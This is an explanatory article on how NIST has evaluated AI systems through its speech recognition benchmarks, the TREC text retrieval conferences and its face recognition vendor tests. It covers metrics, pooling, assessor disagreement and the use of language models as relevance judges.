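# How NIST has measured AI systems: speech recognition tests, TREC and face recognition tests

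## Shared tests and NIST's speech recognition benchmarks, from 1986

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, is a US Department of Commerce agency that works on calibration, reference materials, technical standards and testing methods. NIST (2026) describes itself as the country's lead agency for measurement science and standards. It is not a regulator, so a bad score in its tests does not take a product off the market. It has measured AI systems since the mid-1980s, starting with programs that turn speech into text and adding text search in 1992 and face recognition in 1993. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026, now tests language models, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

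The three older programmes are all shared evaluations, in which many groups' systems do the same task on the same data and one independent body scores them. The organiser and the researchers first agree on a task and a measure. The organiser then collects data, releases part of it for development and holds back the rest. On a set date, every group receives the unseen part, runs its system on it and sends in the output. The organiser scores everything with the same software, and the groups meet at a workshop to compare results and explain their methods. Greenberg (2016), in *The NIST IAD Data Science Evaluation (DSE)*, presents these steps as a cycle that drives research. The test data is held back because a system can do well on familiar recordings by memorising them. Groups don't score their own systems because they could choose the measure that makes their results look best.

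The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for military research, sponsored the speech tests and had a credibility problem to solve. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior figure at Bell Labs, had likened most people in speech recognition to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", and for about a decade before 1986 American government funding for the subject almost disappeared. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, with restarting the funding by putting evaluation first. They think no other sort of programme could have won money in America at the time. According to a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the method began as insurance against fraud. Wayne, in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, gave the official purpose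 as securing speech and language technology for the Defense Department, with an emphasis on objective measurement. Some researchers were unhappy with the approach, and one complaint was that being evaluated felt like going back to first grade.

### The first tests, 1986 to 1988

DARPA's contractors discussed common tests at their autumn 1986 meeting and held the first ones around the next meeting, in March 1987. David Pallett, who worked on the tests at the Bureau, described them in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (1988). The task was Resource Management, in which people read aloud questions and commands for a naval database, such as "Are there fourteen ships at sea". BBN, a contractor in Massachusetts, had written 2,800 such sentences with a vocabulary of 991 entries, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them.

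BBN reported results on only 100 sentences, 25 from each of four speakers (three men and one woman), using a speaker-dependent system, one trained on the voices it would be tested on. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon University reported results on another 100 sentences, ten from each of ten speakers, using a speaker-independent system, which had to recognize voices it had not been trained on. Because the sentences were different, the results mainly show that both systems worked to some degree and can't be used to rank them. Both sites also processed 90 sentences from three people who came in and spoke into a microphone. The systems took about ten times as long to respond as the person had taken to speak.

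Pallett acknowledges that the Bureau had usually taken the first 25 sentences on each speaker's tape, although earlier descriptions had called the selection random. This matters because people tend to read more carefully at the start of a session than at the end. Pallett also reports that for October 1987 the Bureau reused ten sentences per speaker on which BBN's system had made mistakes in March, in order to demonstrate progress. Nobody carried out the analysis, and the hard sentences lowered the overall scores.

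By June 1988 the test had grown to 300 sentences from 12 speakers, and both kinds of system had to process the same sentences. Eight of the 12 speakers also appeared in the material that groups used to develop speaker-independent systems, so researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers that excluded everyone in the test. The Bureau held back more recordings for later years.

The groups also had to agree on how to write a transcript. BBN's system produced "SAN" and "DIEGO" as two words where the reference list had the single entry "SAN-DIEGO". Carnegie Mellon's could produce "CITRUS-1", its internal label for one pronunciation of "citrus". A simple scoring program would mark both as mistakes even though the system had recognised the words. The groups agreed to use one format, the Standard Normalized Orthographic Representation, for all output and reference transcripts. BBN,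 Carnegie Mellon and Texas Instruments also each had their own scoring program, so the Bureau wrote a common one that used the best features of the others and distributed it for the October 1987 tests.

### Word error rate

The measure that came out of this work is still standard. A program first aligns the system's transcript with a reference transcript that people have checked. The two transcripts can line up in many ways, so the program looks for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. Matching words carry no penalty. A missing word and an added word carry equal penalties, which together exceed the penalty for one wrong word. Otherwise, the program could treat each wrong word as one missing word plus one added word, and count it twice.

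It then counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) and divides by N, the number of words actually spoken:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "list all the cruisers that are in the port now", which is ten words, and the system writes "list all cruisers that were in the port right now". The system has left out the first "the" (a deletion), written "were" instead of "are" (a substitution), and added "right" (an insertion). Three errors over ten words give an error rate of 30%. The system got eight of the ten spoken words right, so "percent correct" is 80%. This is higher than 100 minus the error rate, which is 70%, because percent correct doesn't count the inserted word as an error.

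Insertions can also push the error rate above 100%, because the denominator is the number of words the speaker said and a system can add any number of words. If someone says "stop" and the system writes "it's top of", it has made one substitution and two insertions on a single word, an error rate of 300%. Rates above 100% also occurred in practice. Pallett gives substitutions of 78%, insertions of 75% and deletions of 1.5%, a total of 154.5%, as a stand-in for the worst October 1987 results, when systems worked without any grammar.

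At rates like that, the measure becomes doubtful. The researcher Melvyn Hunt pointed out that an alignment program looking for the closest match will pair some words by accident. Hunt simulated eight-word sentences with a 1,000-word vocabulary. For a good system the error was small, with insertions estimated at 2.46% when the true figure was 2.54%. For a very bad system, the program estimated deletions at 0.16% and insertions at 73.2%, when the true figures were 26.9% and 100%. Hunt preferred the percentage of words correct, which stayed accurate in both cases. The field kept word error rate anyway, which is defensible because percent correct doesn't penalize a system for inserting extra words.

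### Harder tasks

The best error rate on Resource Management fell from about 20% to 3.6% in roughly four years, according to Lippmann (1997), *Speech recognition by machines and humans*. Much of this success came from the narrowness of the task. A grammar restricted which word could follow which, so a system faced the equivalent of about 60 choices at each point (a perplexity of about 60). Without the grammar, when any of about 1,000 words could come next, one of the best systems still had a 17% error rate.

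DARPA's next task was the Air Travel Information System, in which people asked a computer about flights. Some of this speech was spontaneous, and it proved harder to recognize than the same words read aloud. DARPA then moved to a much larger vocabulary. Pallett (1992), in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results*, describes a trial run on sentences from the Wall Street Journal, a collection that was to replace Resource Management and supplement the air travel data. NIST sent out the test discs on January 17, four groups returned 22 sets of results by February 17, and NIST reported scores two days later. Because the groups thought their systems were far from finished, NIST published only the best score in each category, without names.

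Those scores are a useful baseline. For speakers the system had never heard, who read the punctuation aloud, the best error rate was 16.6% with a 5,000-word vocabulary and 32.8% with 20,000 words. Without spoken punctuation, the 20,000-word figure was 37.9%. For three speakers who had each supplied about 2,400 training sentences, the 5,000-word figure was 6.7%. Error rates were highest for spontaneous dictation, at 45.5% or more. Changing only the microphone raised one system's error rate from 16.6% to 26.0%. In the 1995 test, which had no vocabulary limit and drew on several business publications, the best system had an error rate of 6.6% with a close-talking microphone, according to Lippmann. Because the test material had changed, the drop from 37.9% to 6.6% is not a precise measure of progress, but the systems had almost certainly improved.

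Newspaper text read aloud is still an unusual kind of speech, and from 1996 to 1999 NIST tested systems on broadcast news. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) report in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* that the lowest error rate fell from 16.2% in the 1997 test to 13.5% in 1998. The 1998 test used two sets of about an hour and a half each, one from the same period as the previous year's recordings and one more recent, which makes the comparison more reliable than most. The system that scored 13.5% had unlimited computing time. The best system that had to finish in under ten times the length of the recording had an error rate of 16.1%.

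Telephone conversation was harder still. The main collection was Switchboard, in which strangers discussed a given topic, with false starts and half-sentences. Early error rates were near 67%, and by 1996 Lippmann was citing 43%. In the March 2000 test, the best single system, from Cambridge University, had an error rate of 25.4% (15.2% substitutions, 7.7% deletions and 2.5% insertions) over 42,993 spoken words (NIST, 2000). The weakest entry scored 49.1%. NIST also combined several systems' transcripts and got 25.1%. This test mixed calls from Switchboard and a second collection, CallHome, so it too differs from the earlier ones.

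The release notes for that test show how an independent scorer earns trust. NIST released the English results on April 5. The next day it recorded a bug in BBN's entry, renamed those results "bbn1-bug", and posted an interim run beside them. On April 11 it added BBN's final debugged run and a debugged run from AT&T, whose system had adapted wrongly on one conversation, and recomputed its own combined result. On May 11 it added a late AT&T entry, labeled "late", and results from the system Dragon had used in 1998, which scored 30.0% and gave readers a comparison with two years earlier. NIST kept the faulty runs in the release. The main table shows the debugged versions, which arrived after the first scores were out, but they are labeled as debugged, so readers can discount them.

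In the Rich Transcription series, NIST expanded its tests from recognizing words to producing what a reader would need from a transcript. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* describes the tasks from 2002 to 2009. Besides transcribing the words, systems had to identify who spoke when, where sentences ended, and where speakers stumbled. The 2002 test covered broadcast news, telephone calls and meetings in English. The spring 2003 test included other languages, and the autumn 2004 test included Mandarin and Arabic. From 2005 the series covered only meetings, in conference and lecture rooms.

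### People and machines in 1997

These percentages don't show how good is good enough. To address that question, Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory gathered published results on six speech collections and compared the lowest machine error rate on each with a low error rate for human listeners on the same or similar material.

| Collection | Speech | Best machine | People |
|---|---|---|---|
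| TI Digits | strings of digits, read | 0.72% of strings | 0.009% of strings |
| Alphabet Letters | letters, read | 5% | 1.6% |
| Resource Management, no grammar | naval queries, read | 17% | 2% |
| North American Business News | news sentences, read, four microphones | 6.6% to about 24% | 0.4% to 0.8% |
| Switchboard | telephone conversation | 43% | 4% |
| Switchboard keywords | 20 words to spot in conversation | 31.1% missed | 7.4% missed |

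In most rows the machine makes at least eight times as many errors as people, but some comparisons are better than others. The 2% for Resource Management comes from people listening to nonsense sentences, so they had no help from meaning, much as the machine had none without its grammar. The letters comparison is unfair to the people, because they heard letters run together while the machine was given them one at a time. The news figures for people come from a majority vote of three listeners, and individuals averaged 1.9%. The 4% for Switchboard is the error rate of transcripts made by court reporters and temporary staff, checked against a careful consensus version.

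Noise widened the gap between human listeners and machines. When car noise was added to Wall Street Journal sentences, listeners' error rate stayed near 1% while the machine's rose to 12.8% at the loudest level, even with an algorithm that had adapted to the noise in advance. Speaking style mattered as much. In one experiment, people held telephone conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. The machine got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversations and 28.8% in the readings.

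Lippmann also gives a reason to think the machine error rates are too low. Each figure comes from a different system tuned to its own collection, and such systems generally made more errors on other collections. As a rule of thumb, developers expected the error rate in real use to be two to four times the rate in a test. In *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (2021), Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues at Google likewise note that even systems with impressive benchmark results struggle to match them in other uses. Researchers have also found higher error rates for children, for the elderly and for Black speakers in the United States, differences that a single average over a test set will hide.

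### The human-parity claims, and speech testing since

Researchers were still using the March 2000 telephone test in 2017. In 2016 a Microsoft team reported that its system had an error rate of 5.8% on the Switchboard half of the test and 11.0% on the CallHome half, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. The team called this human parity. In 2017 an IBM group measured people again, with more careful transcription, and found error rates of 5.1% and 6.8%. IBM's own system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, worse than people on both halves and much worse on CallHome. Later that year Microsoft reached 5.1% on the Switchboard half.

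The claim of human parity therefore depended heavily on which people transcribed the speech and how carefully they worked. Matching a hurried transcriber is a real achievement, and one that few people in 1997 would have expected so soon, but "human parity" suggests more than that. Church and Hestness point out more generally that failing to find a difference between people and machines in one evaluation is far from showing that none exists.

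Another objection to word error rate is that it compares spoken words, whereas most users want written text. KDnuggets' *The Evolution of Speech Recognition Metrics* (2022) describes a stricter alternative, token error rate, which scores the written form, including punctuation, capitals and numerals. It counts a time such as 8:25 as one item, either right or wrong. On the same test sets where machines had matched people by word error rate, they did worse than people by token error rate.

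NIST had largely left the field by 2021. Its last general series was the *Open Speech Analytic Technologies Evaluations* (OpenSAT), which tested speech recognition, keyword search and speech detection in very difficult acoustic conditions. OpenSAT had a pilot in 2017 and its first formal round in 2019. NIST's *Past Projects*, from summer 2026, lists OpenSAT and Rich Transcription as finished.

Developers in 2025 and 2026 mostly measure speech recognition on public collections, and open leaderboards compare free models with commercial services. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026) lists several of these collections, including Common Voice, with volunteers reading in more than 100 languages; GigaSpeech, with 10,000 hours of English from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube; and FLEURS, which covers 102 languages. These are far broader than anything DARPA paid for in 1987. Anyone can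 download them, so a developer can train on the test material, deliberately or by accident, and no outside body has to run the system. NIST's newest programme keeps its test data away from developers, but *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that it has started with models that analyse images.

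## TREC and the shared test collection for text search, from 1992

NIST scored speech recognisers against accurate transcripts of what people had said. To score a search system, it needed to know which documents answer a request, which is harder to establish because people disagree about what counts as an answer and a large collection holds far more documents than anyone can read.

Search researchers already had a test method from experiments that the librarian Cyril Cleverdon ran at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, in the 1950s and 1960s. The Cranfield method uses a test collection: a fixed set of documents, a set of search requests, and relevance judgments, which are an assessor's decisions on whether a document answers a request. Every system ranks the same documents for the same requests, and a system scores well if it puts relevant ones near the top. The original collection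 had 1,400 documents and 225 requests, according to Harman's *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)*, and researchers were still using it heavily in the early 1990s.

At the time, groups made no concerted effort to use the same data and measures, so they could rarely build on one another's results. The largest test collection in common use had only about 12,000 documents, according to Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*. Voorhees (2007) reports in *TREC* that companies running commercial search systems doubted that techniques developed on so little text would work on their systems, and that some experimenters wondered whether test collections had outlived their usefulness.

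### The first conference

Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager behind the speech tests, wanted a much larger collection for TIPSTER, DARPA's programme on text search. He asked Donna Harman of NIST to help create it. Harman built the collection with DARPA's money, then suggested releasing it to the public and holding a workshop where any group could compare results. The workshop became the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which first met in November 1992.

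The collection held about 750,000 documents, roughly 62 times as many as the largest earlier one. They filled 2 gigabytes and came from the Wall Street Journal, the Associated Press, computer magazines, the Federal Register and the Department of Energy. Harman counts 25 participating groups, but *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) lists 22 for that year. In the "ad hoc" task, systems searched the whole collection for 50 new requests, which TREC calls topics. In the "routing" task, they matched standing requests against new documents, as a news clipping service does.

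Each topic stated what made a document relevant. For a topic on natural language processing, for example, a document had to name a company or institution developing or marketing the technology, identify the technology, and mention at least one feature of the product. Groups spent most of their time getting their software to handle so much text, and NIST's *A Brief History of TREC* calls the first year primarily an exercise in scaling up. One clear result was that queries that software built automatically from the topics worked about as well as queries that people built.

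### Pooling and average precision

Judging every document for all 50 topics would have taken more than 37 million decisions. TREC used pooling instead, which means judging only the documents that the submitted systems ranked highest and counting all others as not relevant.

Suppose three runs (a run is one system's set of ranked results) go into a pool of depth 3, which takes the top three documents from each. The first run ranks documents A, B and C, the second B, D and A, and the third E, A and F. Because the runs overlap, the assessor reads six documents instead of nine. If the first run ranks document G fourth, nobody reads it, and it counts as not relevant even if it answers the request.

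For each topic at the first TREC, NIST pooled the top 100 documents from each of 33 runs, for a maximum of 3,300 documents. Harman reports in *Overview of TREC-1* that over a third of these were distinct. To keep judgments consistent, one assessor judged each topic's whole pool. The median topic had about 250 relevant documents.

NIST then scored the rankings. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. Average precision combines the two. For each relevant document the system finds, take the precision at that rank, add these up, and divide by the total number of relevant documents R:

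$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{i}{r_i}$$

Here m is the number of relevant documents found and r_i is the rank of the i-th one. Say a topic has four relevant documents and a system finds three of them, at ranks 1, 3 and 6. The precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the missing document counts as zero. The sum is 2.17, and dividing by four gives 0.54. Averaging this score over all topics gives mean average precision, which was TREC's main measure for years.

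All of this assumes that one assessor's opinion is good enough and that the pool contains nearly all the relevant documents. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

### Assessors who disagree

Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested the first by having more than one person judge the same documents. Her paper *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* describes an experiment with three independent sets of judgments for each of 48 topics from the fourth TREC. She ranked the submitted runs by mean average precision under many combinations of these judgments and measured how far the rankings agreed.

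The assessors agreed poorly. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, report an overlap of 0.36, measured as the judgments in common as a share of all judgments. But the rankings of systems had a correlation of 0.890, measured by Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if every pair of systems comes in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed, so 0.890 means that about 94% of pairs kept their order. The published study, Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, concludes that comparisons between systems are stable despite substantial differences in the judgments.

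This works because a change of assessor affects all the systems at once and averaging over dozens of topics smooths out individual quirks. It's good support for using TREC to decide which of two methods is better, at least when the gap is fairly wide, since the 6% of pairs that swap are likely to be the close ones.

A TREC score can't be read as an absolute grade, because the same system's score changes with the assessor, the topics and the collection. Voorhees calls a direct comparison of scores from two different TRECs invalid, so a rise in the average score from one year to the next doesn't show that search improved. To find out whether it had, the developers of SMART, a search system from Cornell University, kept the version they had entered in each of the first eight TRECs and ran every version on every year's collection. The latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest.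 This test covered only one group's system, but Voorhees notes that SMART's results had consistently tracked those of the other groups.

### Documents nobody judged

The second assumption was not strictly true, because Harman and the computer scientist Justin Zobel independently found relevant documents that the early pools had missed. The missing documents were spread evenly across runs, however, so the gaps did not distort comparisons by hurting some systems more than others.

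Zobel's test for this was to take a run that had contributed to the pool, remove from the answer key every relevant document that only this run had found, and score the run again as if it came from a system built after the judging. On the TREC-5 collection, contributing to the pool had raised a run's score by 0.5% on average and by 3.5% at most. For TREC-3 the average was 2.2%. Because the effects were so small, researchers could fairly reuse the collections to test later systems, which is a large part of why the collections were valuable.

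The result doesn't hold for collections of every size. Chris Buckley and colleagues at NIST studied a collection from 2005 and found that when pools are shallow relative to the number of documents, one type of document can crowd out the rest. The judgments are then biased against any system that retrieves the other types. TREC has run its tasks as separate "tracks" since 1994, and the problem returned in the Deep Learning track, which tested neural networks on web search. The track's document set grew so much in 2021 that NIST discourages researchers from using that year's collection, according to Parry and colleagues. Reading more documents doesn't always help, because a search request on a web-sized collection can turn up thousands of relevant documents and still leave others unfound.

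### What TREC was worth

NIST hired the research institute RTI International to estimate TREC's economic value from 1991 to 2009. Rowe and colleagues at RTI surveyed search researchers and received 404 responses, 93 of them from the United States. The survey asked how respondents had used TREC's collections, methods and workshops and what value they placed on them. From the answers, the team estimated benefits of $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar invested.

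I̶t is easy to read too much into these figures.

The respondents put a dollar value on something they had never had to buy, and people who answer a survey about TREC are likely to be those who found it useful. The estimate also compares what happened with a world without TREC, and a survey can't show what researchers would have built instead. On the other hand, the dollar figures count only savings to researchers, not any gain to people who use search engines.

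Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said that TREC had "revitalized research on information retrieval". But he also told the RTI team that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, when TREC failed to keep up with the amount of text search companies were handling.

### When a collection wears out

Reuse also has a drawback. The Deep Learning collection from 2019 has only 43 topics, yet papers at two conferences in 2024 cited it 32 times. Parry and colleagues had eight search researchers judge the collection again, with two assigned to each topic. The queries are short, come from the Bing search engine and include no statement of what the person wanted. Some are ambiguous. For example, "dog day afternoon meaning" could be about a phrase or a film. Assessors also had to choose among four grades of relevance.

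Agreement with the original judgments was 0.15. Much of the drop from Voorhees's 0.36 came from using four grades of relevance, since overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48 when the team reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant. The system rankings still had a correlation of 0.897, so Voorhees's main result held, but some systems built on large language models ranked much lower under the new judgments.

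The team then ranked documents by the new assessors' grades and scored these rankings against the original judgments, as if they came from search systems. The measure was nDCG@10, which gives credit for each of the top ten documents according to its grade, with less credit further down the list, and divides the total by the best possible total. The human rankings scored about 0.81 at best, and leading systems already score 0.78 to 0.80.

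This is the basis for the argument that a test collection can expire. A second careful person scores 0.81 rather than 1 because they interpret some requests differently from the original assessor, and both interpretations are legitimate. A system that scored 0.90 would therefore have to be matching the original assessor's particular opinions. This can happen even if nobody trains on the answers, because researchers copy the designs of systems that did well on the same collection and train new models on those systems' output. Once this happens, a higher score may no longer mean better search.

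The argument is convincing, but the limit of 0.81 is approximate. It comes from eight people and 43 topics, with a margin of about plus or minus 0.05, and assessors with clearer instructions might have agreed more. The limit also applies only to the top of the ranking. On recall within the first 100 documents, the human rankings still scored much higher.

### Language models as assessors

Judging one TREC track typically takes six contractors two to four weeks. A language model can do it far faster, and Microsoft has used such models alongside human assessors for Bing since late 2022. This raises the question of whether TREC should also use them alongside its assessors.

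The main evidence for using language models to judge relevance comes from the 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and then writes an answer from them. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of judging 77 runs from 19 teams. NIST's assessors judged 27 topics in the usual way. For 29 others, OpenAI's GPT-4o first removed the passages it rated as not relevant, and the assessors judged the rest. For another 30, GPT-4o did the same filtering, and the assessors could also see and correct its grades. In the fourth method, GPT-4o did all the judging.

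On the 27 topics that people had judged unaided, the model's ranking of the runs correlated with theirs at 0.890 on nDCG@20, 0.944 on nDCG@100 and 0.929 on recall. The first figure is about the same as the correlation Voorhees found when one person's judgments replaced another's. Filtering cut the amount people had to read by roughly 40%, but involving people did not bring the results noticeably closer to those of fully human judging. The team concluded that the model could replace human assessors for ranking systems.

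For single topics the correlation was lower, averaging 0.553 on nDCG@20. The model also graded more leniently than the assessor. It rated 384 passages "perfectly relevant" that the assessor rated only "highly relevant", while both rated 263 "perfectly relevant". The team had no money or time for a second human assessor, so nobody knows how much of this difference is ordinary disagreement between human assessors.

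Ian Soboroff of NIST, a co-author of that study, nevertheless opposes the practice. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) points out that a score measures agreement with an answer key. A system loses credit if it finds a good document that the key marks as not relevant, so no system can score higher than the key itself. When a language model writes the key, no system can score higher than that model. A better model released next year will lose credit wherever it correctly disagrees with the key.

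Soboroff had seen something similar in 2001, after replacing TREC's judgments with documents picked at random from the pools. The best systems looked like the worst, because the random picks in effect gave higher scores to systems that found the same documents as the others, and the best systems had found documents the others missed.

Soboroff accepts that a human answer key also limits how good a system can be shown to be, but matching human judgment was always the goal. One can also object that a slow, expensive model could usefully judge fast, cheap ones. Soboroff answers that if a model judges relevance well, people will use it as the search system once hardware allows. That seems right in the long run, but model judges could still be useful until then. Soboroff accepts some uses of models, such as checking assessors' work for mistakes, or scoring systems with a model that has learned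 from human judgments on the same topics and so has information those systems lack.

Later experiments mostly support caution. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that model judges favoured search systems built on language models and often failed to detect small but real differences between systems. They also point out that a high correlation is easier to get when the field includes many weak systems, which any judge can tell from strong ones. They describe a demonstration by Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz in which a run built to exploit the automatic judge came fifth in the 2024 track under automatic judging and 28th under human judging.

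*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that four open models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than human assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower. The models were almost as confident when wrong as when right, and they tended to grade a passage lower when it was shortened with its meaning intact. They were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the numbers may not apply to the strongest models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reported that, on Brazilian Portuguese collections, model judgments reproduced the ranking of systems based on human judgments when the measure was nDCG, but not when it was precision or recall in the top ten.

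### TREC in 2025 and 2026

TREC is still running. Participation peaked at 121 groups in 2011 and fell to 46 in 2023, then recovered to 73 groups from 23 countries in 2025, when the conference took place online. That year's ten tracks included video search, product search and "tip of the tongue" requests from people who half-remember a film or a book. The RAG track drew the most groups, 23. Its requests had grown to several sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) explains that assessors graded each passage from 0 to 4 by how many parts of the request it covered. Language models drafted the lists of parts, and people checked them.

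Written answers are harder to score than ranked lists. Assessors first draw up "nuggets", the facts or questions that a good answer should cover. They then check whether each sentence's cited document supports it, and match the supported sentences to the nuggets. Soboroff and Awad acknowledge that nobody checks whether a supported sentence is true, and that shuffling an answer's sentences wouldn't change its score. A more serious problem is that these collections aren't reusable, because a new answer consists of sentences that no assessor has seen, whereas assessors may already have judged the documents that a new search system returns.

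This puts pressure on TREC to automate judging. NIST's *Call for Participation* for 2026 lists seven tracks, including a new one called AutoJudge. It collects other tracks' runs before anyone has judged them, has participants' language models judge them, and compares the results with the human assessments. In its call for 2027 tracks, TREC (2026) describes automatic assessment as a research topic rather than accepted practice. It considers this research necessary for generated answers, but warns that correlation with past TREC rankings is not enough to validate a new method. The call also requires every proposal to include a plan for judging without relying on NIST's resources, because NIST can't predict what it will be able to pay for.

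## How NIST's face recognition tests work and what they measured, from 1993

TREC gives its documents and judgments away. In face recognition, NIST keeps the test photographs to itself, and developers hand over their software instead.

### How a system compares two faces

A face recognition system turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Templates are small, and those of the most accurate algorithm in NIST's 2018 test were 1,024 bytes each. The system compares two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score is at or above a set threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. The score isn't a probability, and each developer picks its own scale. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, some scores run from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000.

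Systems use these scores for two main jobs. Verification (1:1) checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a border gate compares a traveller with a passport. Identification (1:N) searches one photograph against a database of N people, as when police look for a suspect among mugshots.

Verification has two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between images of different people that the system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

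Suppose a system compares ten pairs of photographs that each show one person, and the scores are 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.52. For ten pairs that show two different people, the scores are 0.71, 0.63, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.37, 0.30, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.09. The error rates then depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
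| 0.6 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 40% |

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the lowest-scoring same-person pair (0.52) scored below three of the different-person pairs. A false non-match rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the false match rate.

Database search has two corresponding error rates. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return anyone at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold.

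Search is harder than verification because every person in the database is another chance of a false match. If the comparisons were independent, which is only roughly true, the two false-alarm rates would be related like this:

$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

With a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 1,000 people would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a search of a million people would do so 63% of the time. A large database therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which causes more misses. Investigators with only a few photographs to search don't need a threshold. The system lists, say, the 50 most similar faces and a person checks them. For this use, NIST counts a miss when the right person is not ranked first, or not within the first 20 or 50.

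### FERET, 1993 to 1998

The first of these programmes, Face Recognition Technology (FERET), began outside NIST in September 1993. The Defense Department's counterdrug technology office funded it, at a cost of more than $6.5 million. Its technical agent, P. Jonathon Phillips, was then at the Army Research Laboratory and later moved to NIST, which now maintains the FERET photographs.

Before FERET, researchers often reported over 95% correct recognition on their own image collections of fewer than 50 people. The FERET programme collected a common database of 14,126 images of 1,199 people in 15 sessions between 1993 and 1996, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*. Researchers received about a third of the image sets, and the government held back the rest.

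*The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Moon and colleagues, 1998) describes the last FERET test, which groups took in September 1996 or March 1997. Each group had three days to run its software at its own site, supervised by an organiser. The software compared 3,323 images with 3,816 others, making more than 12.6 million comparisons. The files had random names so that no program could match people by file name.

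Accuracy depended heavily on when the photographs were taken. When two frontal photographs came from the same session, the best fully automatic system ranked the right person first 95% of the time among 1,196 people. The best result in August 1994 had been 78% among about 300 people. When the photographs came from different days, the best fully automatic system scored about 58%. This last figure is more useful, since almost any system used in practice has to match photographs from different days.

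### The Vendor Tests, 2000 to 2006

The Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) of 2000 measured commercial systems and their progress since FERET. The 2002 test moved to a large set of photographs that the State Department had collected from visa applicants. The database had photographs of 37,437 people, according to *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011). The false non-match rate was about 20% at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

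NIST ran the 2006 test, and 22 organisations from ten countries sent in algorithms, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006*. The test reused the visa photographs and added two sets of sharper pictures from the University of Notre Dame and Sandia National Laboratories. The best false non-match rate was 1%, at the same false match rate as before. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2007) put the improvement since 1993 at about a hundredfold.

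Better software accounts for only part of the drop from 20% to 1%. The 2002 figure comes from small, heavily compressed visa photographs with about 75 pixels between the eyes, and the 2006 figure from six-megapixel photographs with about 400. Phillips and colleagues credit better cameras as well as better algorithms.

The 2006 test also compared software with people at matching faces across changes in lighting. Three algorithms did as well as people or better at every false alarm rate measured. The people didn't know the faces, so the result doesn't show that software is better than they are at recognising a friend.

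### Finished software and sequestered photographs

The main change in 2006 was that NIST ran the software on its own servers. Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues (2009) explain in *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results* that developers delivered finished programs and that the servers had no internet connection. NIST kept the photographs as sequestered data, which the developers never saw.

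NIST still works this way. A developer compiles its algorithm into a software library that fits an interface NIST has specified, and NIST runs the library without seeing how it works. Companies can take part without giving away trade secrets. They also can't train on the test photographs or tune the software to those particular faces. The weakness of the public speech and search collections is that developers can do both with the test data.

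Because NIST keeps the test images hidden, outsiders can't repeat the test or inspect the data, which has had faults. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) reports that some images in the hidden set were unsuitable, including tattoos, T-shirts and photographs hanging on walls. Correcting for them lowered every algorithm's miss rate. It is reassuring that NIST found and disclosed the problem itself, but nobody else could have found it. Everyone also depends on one laboratory's computers. In August 2025 the tests stopped for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

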